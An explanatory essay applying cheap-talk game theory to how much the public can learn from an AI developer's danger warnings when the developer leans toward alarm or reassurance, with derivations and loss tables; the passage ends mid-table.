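# How much an AI developer's danger warnings can tell us when we do not know which way it leans

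## What a developer can credibly say when its lean is known

Companies that build advanced AI know more than anyone about how dangerous their models are. They run most of the tests, see the failures first, and choose what to publish. When a company announces that its new model is dangerous or safe, regulators and the public have to decide how much to believe it. This is hard because the company knows more than they do, and because they may not know which announcement would benefit it.

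A developer can benefit from raising alarm. If it persuades the public that AI is dangerous, it may win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, and it also advertises the power of its own technology. A developer can also benefit from reassuring the public, because it can release its models sooner and under fewer restrictions if they pass for safe. How much developers have gained either way is an empirical question, but the theory assumes only that both motives are possible.

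Economists have a standard account of an easier case, in which the listener knows exactly how the speaker's interests differ from the listener's own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) describes a game between an informed speaker and a listener whose decision affects them both. *Lecture 4* of an MIT graduate course (Wolitzky, 2024) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that talk with no direct consequences for the speaker has different effects between allies than between adversaries. Sobel and Crawford studied the cases in between. An AI developer and the public are one such case, because neither gains from a wildly wrong picture of the danger, but they may disagree about which picture is best.

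### The game and its terms

The developer privately learns its new model's danger level, θ, which runs from 0 for a harmless model to 1 for the most dangerous one possible. The public knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the developer makes a statement, the public forms an estimate of the danger, y, and acts on it. The public's loss is the average squared gap between y and θ, so an error twice as large counts four times as much. The public minimizes this loss by setting y to the average of all the danger levels that fit what it has heard.

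The developer's statement is cheap talk, meaning that it requires no sacrifice, binds nobody, and cannot be checked by the listener. This excludes much of what real developers do, such as publishing test results that others can repeat or postponing a profitable launch. Economists treat acts that require a sacrifice separately, as signalling. A 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of a college degree, which can persuade an employer because it is harder for some people to earn than for others. Cheap talk can still matter, because the listener responds to it and the response can seriously harm both sides. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, regard the inference that it cannot matter as a verbal confusion.

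The developer's lean, β, is how far above or below the true danger level θ it wants the public's estimate y to be. Economists call this bias. An alarm-leaning developer wants the public to overestimate the danger by an amount b (β = +b), a reassurance-leaning developer wants the public to underestimate it by b (β = −b), and an honest developer has no lean (β = 0). The developer's loss is the squared gap between y and the estimate it wants, θ + β.

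Under these definitions, the alarm-leaning developer wants the public to overestimate the danger, but only by b. If b is 0.1 and the true danger is 0.4, it wants the public to believe 0.5, and it dislikes estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 equally. An example might be a firm that would welcome strict licensing but not a ban on its product. The developer and the public disagree about how high the estimate should be, but they agree that it should be higher for a more dangerous model, and the developer can say something credible only because of that agreement.

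In this game, the public's estimate is a single number that drives both regulation and the developer's commercial reputation, so the developer cannot frighten legislators while it soothes customers. The MIT lecture partly defends this simplification by treating the number as the decision the listener would ideally make if it knew every dimension of the real situation. On that reading, θ is the degree of caution the public would choose if it knew what the developer knows. The defence works less well for the developer, because a firm that profits from alarm in the legislature and suffers from it in the market has only one net lean in the game and makes one statement to everybody.

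In an equilibrium, neither the developer nor the public gains by changing its own behavior alone. The developer speaks in the way that serves it best, given how the public interprets its statements, and the public's interpretation is right on average, given how the developer speaks.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose an alarm-leaning developer reports the true danger θ exactly and the public believes every report. If its lean b is 0.1 and the true danger is 0.4, the developer could get the public estimate it wants by reporting 0.5, so it has no reason to keep reporting exactly. If the public expects this exaggeration and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the developer does best to add 0.2. Farrell and Rabin generalize this: against any fixed discount c, the speaker claims θ + b + c.

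A speaker with a lean can still convey some information. Farrell and Rabin point out that the opposite conclusion assumes talk must have a precise meaning if it has any. If the public only ever forms one of a few widely spaced estimates, the developer cannot exaggerate slightly. It can tell the truth or exaggerate a lot, and a large exaggeration may push the public's estimate well past the one the developer wants.

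In a small example from Wolitzky, the spacing comes from the facts themselves, because the danger can take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The developer's lean is 3/16 toward alarm, so if its model is harmless, it wants an estimate of 3/16. The truth would produce an estimate of 0, which is 3/16 too low for the developer, while a claim of 1/4, if believed, would be only 1/16 too high, so the developer exaggerates. If the lean were smaller than 1/8, half the distance between neighbouring values, exaggerating would miss the developer's preferred estimate by more than honesty would, and the developer would tell the truth at every level. Dividing the scale more finely lowers this threshold, and on a continuous scale any lean, however slight, rules out full honesty.

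### Ranges in place of numbers

If the facts do not come in widely spaced steps, the developer can still describe them in widely spaced categories. In the simplest case, it says "low danger" when θ is below some boundary t and "high danger" when θ is above it. On hearing "low danger", the public knows only that θ is between 0 and t, so it sets its estimate at the midpoint, t/2. On hearing "high danger", it chooses the midpoint of the remaining range, (1 + t)/2.

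The boundary cannot lie just anywhere. A developer whose model sits exactly at t must be indifferent between the two statements. If it preferred to say "high danger", so would developers with slightly safer models, and they would stop saying "low danger" as the equilibrium requires. Because squared losses treat misses in either direction alike, indifference means that the estimate this developer wants, t + b, lies exactly halfway between the two estimates on offer:

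t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With no lean, the boundary falls in the middle of the scale. A lean toward alarm pushes it down, so that "high danger" covers more than half of all cases. The MIT lecture explains why this wider range removes the temptation to exaggerate. As the boundary moves down, the midpoint of the upper range moves only half as far, so the distance between them grows. Eventually, if a developer at the boundary said "high danger", it would frighten the public more than even an alarm-leaning developer wants. The boundary stays on the scale only if the lean, b, is less than 1/4.

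The same reasoning extends to a longer vocabulary of N statements, each standing for its own range. Suppose two neighbouring ranges were equally long. The boundary between them would then lie halfway between the two estimates, and a developer at the boundary who wanted an estimate b higher than the truth would choose the upper statement. To make the developer indifferent between the two statements, the halfway point has to rise by b. If the lower range stays fixed, the upper estimate must rise by 2b. Because an estimate is the midpoint of its range, the top of the upper range must then rise by 4b. For an alarm-leaning developer, each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

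This growth uses up the scale quickly. Write L for the length of the lowest range. The lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the scale from 0 to 1:

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The lowest range must have some length, so L has to be positive, and that is possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Two statements therefore require b below 1/4, three require b below 1/12, and four require b below 1/24. Economists call such a division of the scale a partition. Its coarseness, meaning how few distinct statements an equilibrium can sustain, depends only on the size of the lean.

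No other way of communicating does better, because Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of the game amounts to a partition of this kind. The developer always chooses the estimate nearest to θ + b from those its words can produce. As θ rises, this choice never moves down, so the danger levels that lead to any one estimate form an unbroken interval. Neighbouring estimates must also be at least 2b apart, because the lower one cannot lie above the boundary t between their intervals, and the upper one must be as far above t + b as the lower one is below it. This spacing limits how many estimates fit on the scale. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, gave a counterexample to them, and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

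### What three sizes of lean cost the public

Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, give the developer's average loss with N messages as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² + 2)/3. The developer's loss always exceeds the public's by exactly b², as Wolitzky shows, so subtracting b² leaves the public's loss:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is what the public would lose if the developer used N ranges of equal length. The rest of the formula is the additional loss from the ranges being unequal. With one message, the formula gives 1/12, or about 0.0833, which is the public's loss when it learns nothing and picks the middle of the scale.

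| Size of the lean (b) | Most messages possible | Ranges, for an alarm-leaning developer | Public's estimates | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.07; 0.30; 0.73 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 | 0.15; 0.65 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.0833 |

A developer with a lean of 0.05 can credibly make three different statements, which could be labelled low, medium and high. "High" covers a range of danger levels four times as wide as "low" does. Even so, these statements remove about four fifths of the loss the public would suffer with no information.

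At a lean of 0.1 the middle category disappears. The boundary between the remaining two is 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3, so "high danger" now means only "not among the safest three tenths", which is far weaker than its ordinary sense. The developer says it of seven models in ten, and two in every seven of those lie in the safer half of the scale. The public knows all this and estimates the danger at 0.65 when it hears "high danger". Communication still reduces the loss by 63 per cent compared with ignorance.

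The developer is not lying when it says "high danger" of a model at 0.35, by the reasoning the MIT lecturer gave a student who asked a similar question. In equilibrium the statement means that θ is above the boundary, which is true, and the listener understands it that way. Stronger language would not help the developer. If it said "catastrophic" of every model above 0.3, a public that knew its habits would still estimate 0.65. Farrell and Rabin observe that "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" would work as well as "high" and "low" if both sides understood the code.

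When the lean is between 0.1 and 0.25, the developer can still make two credible statements, but "low danger" covers fewer models as the lean grows. At a lean of 0.2 it covers only the safest tenth of models, and the public's loss has risen to 0.0608. At 0.25 the boundary between the two statements reaches zero, so "high danger" covers every model and the public learns nothing. A developer that wants to exaggerate by only a quarter of the scale therefore cannot credibly tell the public anything, even though both agree that estimates should rise with danger.

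### The equilibrium with no information, and why theorists pass over it

Even when the lean is small, the public may learn nothing. Suppose the public ignores whatever the developer says. The developer then has no reason to match its words to the facts and may as well say the same thing about every model. If it does, the public is right to ignore it, and the public's estimate stays at 1/2 and its loss at 0.0833. The public would also ignore any unexpected phrase, so the developer gains nothing by trying one. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every game of cheap talk, including one where the speaker is perfectly honest.

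The game also has equilibria with fewer messages than the maximum. At a lean of 0.05, it has a three-message equilibrium, a two-message equilibrium (with a loss of 0.0233) and a babbling equilibrium. The losses in the table are therefore the smallest possible in equilibrium, and a reader may fairly ask why anyone should expect the best case.

Sobel and Crawford's reason is that, before the developer learns how dangerous its model is, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. The public prefers it because it makes their estimates more accurate. An alarm-leaning developer prefers it too, because keeping the public vague and nervous would not raise their average estimate. In every equilibrium the public interprets statements correctly on average, so their estimates average 1/2, the true average danger. This is b below the average the developer wants, which accounts for the unavoidable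 b² in its loss. The rest of its loss depends on how closely the estimate follows the danger from one model to the next, and both sides want it to follow as closely as possible.

If everyone knows that a developer favours alarm, its warnings cannot, on average, make the public more afraid than if the developer had said nothing. Each report of "high danger" raises the public's estimate of the danger and each report of "low danger" lowers it, and over many models these changes cancel out. This result depends on the public knowing the developer's lean exactly and interpreting its reports accordingly.

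The developer prefers informative talk as a policy before it learns how dangerous its model is, but once it knows, it may rather be ignored. Suppose its lean is 0.1 and the model turns out to have a danger level of 0.4. The developer wants the public to estimate 0.5, which is what the public would estimate if it ignored the developer. But when the public listens, the developer can only lead it to an estimate of 0.15 or 0.65. Any alarm-leaning developer with this lean would rather be ignored if its model's danger level is between about 0.23 and 0.48.

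Antić and Persico report that applied papers usually adopt the most informative equilibrium for Sobel and Crawford's reason, which is that it benefits both parties. Mutual benefit does not by itself show how the parties would reach that equilibrium, however, and several economists have looked for a stronger justification. Farrell and Rabin argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. They consider it absurd to treat all speech as noise when interests largely agree. But they do not claim that talk will always convey as much as incentives allow. In one of their examples, a worker would be better off withholding some knowledge, and the fully revealing equilibrium survives only because the employer treats even "I refuse to tell you" as a disclosure.

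Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, propose a more formal test, which an equilibrium passes if a speaker at the very bottom of the scale would not want to reveal its position even if it could. For an alarm-leaning developer, the bottom of the scale is a harmless model, and an admission of harmlessness seems easy to believe because it runs against the developer's interest. With a lean of 0.1, such a developer wants an estimate of 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would rather admit that the model is harmless and get 0. In the equilibrium with two messages it gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it has no reason to admit this. The paper shows that, under a condition that the uniform scale and squared losses satisfy, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach an informative equilibrium in a different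 way. They restrict players to strategies that move in one direction (here, a more dangerous model never brings a milder statement) and show that, under a similar condition, two sides that keep adjusting to each other's behaviour converge on a single outcome.

Together, these arguments make the most informative equilibrium a reasonable benchmark for parties that share a language and have time to learn each other's habits. But that equilibrium may not occur, because it is also an equilibrium for the public to ignore AI companies altogether, and no single company can persuade a public that has stopped listening.

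### Which end of the scale goes vague

An alarm-leaning developer's statements cover broader, vaguer ranges when the danger is high. The developer is tempted to exaggerate, so a warning of high danger is credible only if exaggerating with it would make the public believe the danger is even greater than the developer wants them to think. Only a broad range has that effect. The developer has no temptation to understate, so when it says "low danger" and gives up the higher estimate it generally favours, the public can take the statement to mean a narrow range.

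A developer that leans toward reassurance gives the public less detail about low danger than about high danger, the reverse of one that leans toward alarm. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, covers a speaker who wants a lower decision than the listener does, and shows that each range is shorter than the one below it by four times the disagreement. With a lean of 0.1, the boundary moves from 0.3 to 0.7. "Low danger" then covers everything from 0 to 0.7 and leads the public to an estimate of 0.35, while "high danger" covers only 0.7 to 1 and leads to an estimate of 0.85. The limit on the number of messages and the public's loss of 0.0308 stay the same.

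Where on the danger scale a developer's warnings are imprecise matters, even when the squared losses are equal. If the public mainly needs to tell a serious danger from an extreme one, an alarm-leaning developer is a poor source because it gives the same warning for both. A developer that leans equally far toward reassurance separates the most dangerous models from the rest but doesn't distinguish harmless models from moderately dangerous ones. Squared loss treats an error near the top of the scale as no worse than an error of the same size near the bottom, which is a questionable assumption for AI.

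How the public should interpret each message therefore depends on which way the developer leans. If the developer leans toward alarm, the public should estimate the danger at 0.65 after hearing "high danger" and at 0.15 after hearing "low danger". If it leans toward reassurance, the estimates should be 0.85 and 0.35. A public that mistook a reassurance-leaning developer for an alarm-leaning one would estimate the danger at 0.15 after hearing "low danger", although the models described that way have an average danger of 0.35. Knowing the size of the lean would not prevent this mistake unless the public also knew its direction.

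## When alarm and reassurance are equally likely motives

Suppose now that the public knows how far the developer would like to move the public's estimate, but not in which direction. The lean is +b or −b with equal odds, and only the developer knows which, so the average lean the public expects, μ, is zero. The rest of the game stays the same. Both the public and the developer do better than before, even though the public no longer knows which way to correct what it hears.

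Li (2003), in *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, modelled an expert whose direction of bias the listener does not know. Li proved that every equilibrium still divides the scale into ranges, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and that disclosing the bias never benefits the listener or the expert. The listener does better when the two directions are closer to equally likely, or when the bias is smaller. Similarly, Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found many cases in which both sides gain if the bias stays hidden.

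With even odds, the equilibria follow from the definitions of the game by fairly short calculations, which also show where the gain comes from.

### Two statements

Suppose the developer can say only "low danger" or "high danger", and the public's estimates after the two statements are equally far from 1/2, the middle of the scale. The developer picks the statement that brings the public's estimate closer to the one it wants. An alarm-leaning developer wants θ + b, so it says "high danger" when θ + b is above 1/2, that is, when θ is above 1/2 − b. A reassurance-leaning developer wants θ − b, so it says "high danger" only when θ is above 1/2 + b.

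The statement "low danger" therefore comes from alarm-leaning developers with models between 0 and 1/2 − b, and from reassurance-leaning developers with models between 0 and 1/2 + b. Each group's average danger is half the length of its range, and each group turns up in proportion to that length. The public's estimate is the weighted average:

½(1/2 − b)² + ½(1/2 + b)² = 1/4 + b².

By symmetry, "high danger" leads to an estimate of 3/4 − b². The two estimates are equally far from 1/2, as supposed, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one with two statements, because any other midpoint between the estimates would produce behaviour that leads to a different midpoint.

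With a lean of 0.1, the alarm-leaning developer says "high danger" of every model above 0.4, and the reassurance-leaning developer says it of every model above 0.6. The public estimates the danger at 0.26 after "low danger" and 0.74 after "high danger". If the public knew which way the developer leaned, its estimates would be 0.15 and 0.65 for a lean toward alarm, or 0.35 and 0.85 for a lean toward reassurance. The estimates made without that knowledge are close to the averages of these, 0.25 and 0.75, but differ slightly because the statement is also evidence about the motive. After "low danger", for example, there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer leans toward reassurance.

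With two possible statements, the public's loss is 1/48 + b²/2 − b⁴ when it does not know which way the developer leans and 1/48 + b² when it does. Not knowing the direction therefore removes slightly more than half of the loss that the lean adds. This happens because a developer known to lean toward alarm switches to "high danger" at 1/2 − 2b, whereas an alarm-leaning developer whose direction is unknown switches at 1/2 − b, half as far from the middle. When the public knows that the developer leans toward alarm, it marks down both statements, and the developer responds by using the stronger one more freely.

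Statements also remain informative at much larger leans when both motives are equally likely. The boundaries stay on the scale until b reaches 1/2, whereas nothing informative remains once b reaches 1/4 if the direction is known. At 1/2, an alarm-leaning developer says "high danger" of every model and a reassurance-leaning one says "low danger" of every model, so the statement reveals only the motive. Little information is left by b = 0.4, where the estimates are 0.41 and 0.59 and the loss is 0.0752, compared with 0.0833 for complete ignorance.

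### Any number of statements

The larger change appears when the developer has more than two statements to choose from. If they are ordered by the estimates they produce, every statement except the first and last has a neighbour on each side. The developer uses such a statement when the estimate it wants falls between two boundaries, each halfway between the statement's estimate and a neighbour's. An alarm-leaning developer therefore uses it for danger levels in that range shifted down by b, and a reassurance-leaning developer uses it for danger levels in that range shifted up by b.

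The public considers both ranges equally likely, so the average danger is midway between the two unshifted boundaries and does not depend on b. Because each estimate lies midway between its own boundaries, and each boundary lies midway between two neighboring estimates, the estimates are equally spaced, a distance d apart.

The ends of the scale need separate treatment, because there the shifted ranges run off the edge. Let m be the boundary above the lowest statement. An alarm-leaning developer uses that statement for danger levels from 0 to m − b, and a reassurance-leaning developer uses it from 0 to m + b. The average danger across the two is (m² + b²)/(2m). This must equal m − d/2, since the lowest estimate lies half a spacing below the boundary. Solving for m and subtracting d/2 gives the lowest estimate:

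½√(d² + 4b²).

The highest estimate lies equally far below 1. With N statements there are N − 1 gaps of length d between the lowest estimate and the highest, and these gaps together with the two end pieces must fill the scale:

(N − 1)d + √(d² + 4b²) = 1.

The left side falls to 2b as d shrinks to zero and rises without limit as d grows. So if b is below 1/2, exactly one positive spacing d solves the equation for every N. When N = 2, the solution is d = 1/2 − 2b², which matches the two estimates found above.

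A developer with a lean of 0.1 can therefore have five different credible statements to choose from, or even fifty, whereas a developer known to lean towards alarm by the same amount could have only two. With five statements, the public's estimates are 0.182 apart, at 0.14, 0.32, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.86. The public's loss is 0.0257 with two statements, 0.0157 with three, 0.0110 with five and 0.0092 with ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first few statements.

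### Why the leans cancel in the middle

When both leans are equally likely, the cycle of exaggeration and discounting that prevents full honesty when the public knows the developer's lean does not start. Suppose the developer asks for the danger estimate it wants the public to adopt. A request for 0.5 comes either from an alarm-leaning developer with a model whose danger is 0.4 or from a reassurance-leaning developer with a model whose danger is 0.6. The public cannot tell which, so its best response is to adopt the average, 0.5, which is the estimate the developer requested. A developer that expects no discount has no reason to exaggerate further.

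If the public knew that a developer leaned toward alarm by 0.1, it would like to commit to accepting whatever estimate the developer wanted. Its error would then be at most 0.1 and its loss at most 0.01, about a third of the 0.0308 it loses in the best equilibrium without that commitment. But it could not keep the promise, because once it heard the estimate it would want to subtract 0.1. When alarm and reassurance are equally likely, the public doesn't need to make this promise. Even a public that isn't credulous would accept the estimate, because that is the best it can do with what it knows.

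The two possible biases no longer cancel out near the ends of the range. An alarm-leaning developer never wants an estimate below b, so a request for less than b must come from a reassurance-leaning developer, and the public would correct it upwards. Similarly, only an alarm-leaning developer would request an estimate above 1 − b, and the public would correct that downwards.

A general result in Gordon's *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (2011) fits this pattern. If a speaker always wants a higher decision than the listener does, or always wants a lower one, the number of messages has a ceiling. Gordon calls a bias "outward" if the speaker wants a higher decision than the listener at the top of the scale and a lower one at the bottom. Under an outward bias, equilibria exist with every number of messages.

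Gordon's listener knows the speaker's bias, which varies with the facts, whereas the public here does not know which way a developer leans. The two games still match if we sort developers by the estimate they want instead of by how dangerous their models are. If the public knew which estimate a developer wanted, it would choose that estimate in the middle of the range and a less extreme one at both ends. However, Gordon's theorem does not directly apply, because it assumes that preferences change smoothly, and here the public's preferred response jumps at the end of the range of estimates that one kind of developer wants. The equation for d establishes the result instead.

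*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) applies Gordon's distinction outside the theory of advice, in a model of electricity pricing. If the sender and receiver agree at some point within the range of possible facts, and the sender wants something more extreme on both sides of that point (an outward bias), the model allows any number of messages. If the point of agreement lies outside the range, only finitely many are possible. Disagreement in opposite directions removes this limit, whether because one sender's interests change sign or because the receiver cannot tell two kinds of sender apart.

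### The loss with unlimited statements

As the number of statements grows, the spacing between estimates shrinks toward zero, and the estimates fill the range from b to 1 − b. In the limit, an alarm-leaning developer gets exactly the estimate it wants for every danger level up to 1 − 2b. It gives the strongest available warning about all its models above that level, and the public estimates their danger at 1 − b, which is their true average.

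This is enough to work out the public's loss. For a share 1 − 2b of an alarm-leaning developer's models, the estimate is too high by exactly b, which contributes (1 − 2b)b². For the remaining models, the estimate is the midpoint of a range of length 2b, which contributes (2/3)b³. A reassurance-leaning developer is the mirror image and causes the same loss. The total is

b² − (4/3)b³.

The developer's own loss is (8/3)b³. It comes only from the models at the end of the scale, where the public will not go as far as the developer would like. The table compares these figures with those for the best equilibrium when the public knows which way the developer leans.

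| Size of the lean (b) | Public's loss, direction known | Public's loss, even odds, two statements | Public's loss, even odds, unlimited statements | Developer's loss, direction known | Developer's loss, even odds, unlimited statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0221 | 0.0023 | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0257 | 0.0087 | 0.0408 | 0.0027 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0482 | 0.0417 | 0.1458 | 0.0417 |
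| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0752 | 0.0747 | 0.2433 | 0.1707 |

At a lean of 0.1, the public's loss is more than two thirds lower when the public does not know the direction. At 0.25, a developer could say nothing credible if the public knew the direction, but it can halve the public's loss if the public does not. The public's loss rises as b increases to 1/2, in line with Li's finding that a smaller bias is better for the listener.

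Even odds reduce the public's loss by the largest proportion when the lean is small. At a lean of 0.01, a developer whose direction is known can make seven distinct statements and leaves the public with a loss of 0.0033. With even odds and unlimited statements, the loss is 0.0001, about a thirtieth as much. A small lean directly causes little distortion, on the order of b². When the direction is known, most of the loss comes from the wide ranges the developer must use to be credible, and even odds make those ranges unnecessary.

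In one entry in the table, the public loses more when it does not know which way the developer leans. At a lean of 0.05, two statements with even odds leave a larger loss (0.0221) than three statements with a known direction (0.0159). Not knowing the direction helps the public there only if the developer has more than two statements to choose from. Three are enough, and the loss with even odds is then 0.0109.

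The developer gains even more than the public does when the public doesn't know its direction. An alarm-leaning developer with a lean of 0.1 gets exactly the estimate it wants for four fifths of its models. For the most dangerous fifth it gets 0.9, which is less than it wants but closer than the 0.65 it would get if the public knew its direction. It would not prefer to have its lean disclosed at any danger level.

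The developer can also move the public's average estimate away from 1/2, which it could not do when its lean was known. With even odds and unlimited statements, a developer with a lean of b towards alarm raises the average estimate by b(1 − 2b), and one with the same lean towards reassurance lowers it by the same amount. At a lean of 0.1, the averages are 0.58 and 0.42. The public is right on average only across both kinds of developer, and whichever kind it faces misleads it in that developer's favour. The public accepts this because it would otherwise hear much less.

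Squared loss understates how bad the even-odds result can be, because it treats each model separately and doesn't measure whether the errors fall on the same side. If one developer speaks about many models, or if all developers lean the same way, the public's errors reinforce each other, and regulation will be consistently too strict or too lax.

### Whether a long vocabulary would emerge

The figures for unlimited statements describe the best case. The game also has an equilibrium with two statements, another with three, and one in which the public ignores every statement. Sobel and Crawford expect the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it in advance, and that reason applies here too.

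Gordon gives another reason. He disturbs an equilibrium slightly, lets each side repeatedly respond to the other's latest behaviour, and checks whether they return to the equilibrium. If the bias is outward, no equilibrium with a finite number of messages is stable in this sense. Gordon leaves open whether equilibria with infinitely many messages are stable.

The same instability appears with even odds and a lean of 0.1. In the equilibrium with two statements, the public's estimates are 0.26 and 0.74. Suppose a few reassurance-leaning developers with almost harmless models begin to say "negligible danger", and the public learns to respond with an estimate near 0. Any developer that wants an estimate below 0.13 now prefers this statement to "low danger". That includes reassurance-leaning developers whose models have a danger of up to 0.23 and alarm-leaning ones whose models have a danger of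 up to 0.03. The public therefore raises its estimate for "negligible danger" to about 0.10. The phrase remains in use, though it no longer means that a model is almost harmless, and if both sides keep adjusting, they reach the equilibrium with three statements.

A developer known to lean toward alarm by the same amount would never start this process, because even with a harmless model it prefers the estimate that "low danger" produces to an estimate of 0. When alarm and reassurance are equally likely, some developer always wants a more extreme estimate than the existing words can produce, so it would use a new word that produced one.

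### Coarse messages and ambiguous ones

An unlimited vocabulary does not make the developer fully informative. Even at a lean of 0.1, where there is no limit to how many statements the public can distinguish, the public's loss stays at 0.0087. An honest developer that could say only "low", "medium" and "high", each for a third of the scale, would leave a loss of 0.0093. With four equal categories, the loss would be 0.0052. The public therefore learns about as much from the leaning developer as it would from an honest one limited to three categories, and clearly less than from an honest one with four.

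An ambiguous message loses information differently from a coarse one. A coarse message covers one continuous range of danger levels. When a developer with a known alarm lean of 0.1 says "high danger", its model's danger level could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. An ambiguous message can be exact and still fit two separate levels. If both motives are equally likely and the developer has unlimited statements to choose from, a statement that leads to an estimate of 0.5 means either exactly 0.4 or exactly 0.6, depending on whether the developer leans toward alarm or reassurance. The two levels are always 2b apart, however precise the wording.

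Ambiguity already appears with five statements. At a lean of 0.1, the middle statement comes from alarm-leaning developers whose models have a danger between 0.31 and 0.49, and from reassurance-leaning developers whose models have a danger between 0.51 and 0.69. The public estimates the danger at 0.5 as the best compromise between the two groups, although no developer makes this statement about a model whose danger is 0.5.

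The extra statements don't help with some decisions. Suppose a regulator only needs to know whether a model's danger is above or below 1/2, and classifies the model by the estimate. With a lean of 0.1 and two statements, the regulator misclassifies the alarm-leaning developer's models with danger between 0.4 and 0.5 and the reassurance-leaning developer's models with danger between 0.5 and 0.6, or one model in ten. With unlimited statements it misclassifies the same models, because the extra statements only help it tell apart models on the same side of 1/2. If the regulator knew that the developer leaned toward alarm, it would misclassify every model between 0.3 and 0.5, or one in five.

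Learning the developer's lean later can resolve an ambiguous statement but not a coarse one. Suppose an ambiguous statement led the public to estimate 0.5, and the public later learned by surprise that the developer leaned toward alarm. It could then correct the estimate to exactly 0.4. The same discovery would add nothing to a coarse statement, because the public already knew that speaker's lean. But the correction works only if the developer did not expect exposure when it made the statement. A developer that knows the public will learn its lean chooses its words for a public that will discount them, and its statements again cover wide ranges. Li's result that disclosure never helps is therefore compatible with the public very much wanting to know the lean after it has heard the statement.

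### What the result assumes about beliefs

Uncertainty about a speaker's motives does not always improve communication. Battaggion and Karakoç (2022), in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, place Li's paper among several in which revealing an expert's bias weakens communication. They describe the uncertainty in those papers as being about the size of the bias, but in Li's paper it is about the direction. In their own model, uncertainty can weaken communication. Each expert receives a yes-or-no signal and is either moderate or radical, and radicals always favour a higher decision. In one equilibrium, the radicals give the same advice whatever they have seen. This makes the listener sceptical of every expert, which gives the moderates less reason to be truthful. Because the radicals all lean the same way, their distortions do not cancel. The benefit in Li's game comes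 from the balance between opposite leans, and uncertainty helps only because it keeps the public from telling them apart.

Both sides must also agree on the odds and know that they agree. In *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, Miura and Yamashita (2018) find that communication can suffer badly when a speaker and a listener have almost the same interests but only approximate common knowledge of the speaker's bias.

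This could happen to an AI developer. Suppose it leans toward alarm by 0.1 and the public considers both leans equally likely, but the developer wrongly believes that the public thinks it is alarmist and will subtract 0.1 from whatever it says. To get the estimate it wants, the developer overstates the danger by 0.2. The public sees no reason to subtract anything and takes the statement at face value, so its estimate is too high by 0.2, twice the error the developer intended. Over the middle of the scale, the public's loss is 0.04, compared with 0.0308 if everyone had known which way the developer leaned.

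## Unequal odds, and developers that may be honest

An even split between the two motives is a special case. The public will usually suspect one motive more than the other, and it may also think the developer has no lean at all. With unequal odds alone, let p be the probability that the developer leans toward alarm by b, and 1 − p the probability that it leans toward reassurance by the same amount. The average lean μ is then (2p − 1)b, which is zero at even odds and equals b when the public is certain that the developer leans toward alarm.

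### How the average lean spaces the estimates

As before, the developer makes a middle statement (any except the lowest and highest) when the estimate it wants falls within a range that reaches halfway to each neighbouring estimate. But the two leans no longer cancel, so the models for which the developer makes the statement have an average danger μ below the midpoint of the range. The public must choose that average as its estimate.

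The range extends half a gap up from the estimate and half a gap down. Its midpoint is therefore above the estimate by a quarter of the difference between the two gaps. Setting this equal to μ gives

upper gap = lower gap + 4μ.

Crawford and Sobel's rule for a known lean has the same form, with b in place of μ. If the public thinks the developer is more likely to lean toward alarm than toward reassurance, the gaps widen as the danger rises and soon use up the scale. At even odds they don't widen, which is why the number of statements had no limit.

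The average lean thus determines how coarse the developer's language must be, while the spread of possible leans determines how ambiguous each statement is. If a middle statement covers a range of length L for each kind of developer, the public's average squared error after hearing it is

L²/12 + (b² − μ²).

The first term is the loss from a coarse message. The second is the variance of the lean, which does not shrink as the range gets shorter. With b at 0.1, the second term is 0.01 at even odds, 0.0075 when p is 0.75, and zero when the public knows the direction of the lean. Moving away from even odds makes each statement less ambiguous, but it also widens the ranges, and the loss from wider ranges outweighs the gain.

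The ranges extend past the ends of the scale, as they did at even odds. By the same calculation as before, the lowest estimate is ½√((d − 2μ)² + 4v) and the highest is 1 − ½√((D + 2μ)² + 4v), where d is the lowest gap, D is the highest gap and v is the variance b² − μ². With N statements, the gaps take up (N − 1)d + 2μ(N − 1)(N − 2), and the two end pieces must fill the rest of the scale.

### Three chances in four of alarm

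Suppose b is 0.1 and p is 0.75, so the average lean is 0.05 and each gap exceeds the last by 0.2. Five statements are impossible, because the gaps would add up to more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. Four statements just fit, and the lowest gap is then 0.011.

| Statement | Models of an alarm-leaning developer | Models of a reassurance-leaning developer | Public's estimate | Share of all models |
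|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 0.003 | 0 to 0.203 | 0.097 | 5% |
| Second | 0.003 to 0.114 | 0.203 to 0.314 | 0.108 | 11% |
| Third | 0.114 to 0.425 | 0.314 to 0.625 | 0.319 | 31% |
| Highest | 0.425 to 1 | 0.625 to 1 | 0.730 | 53% |

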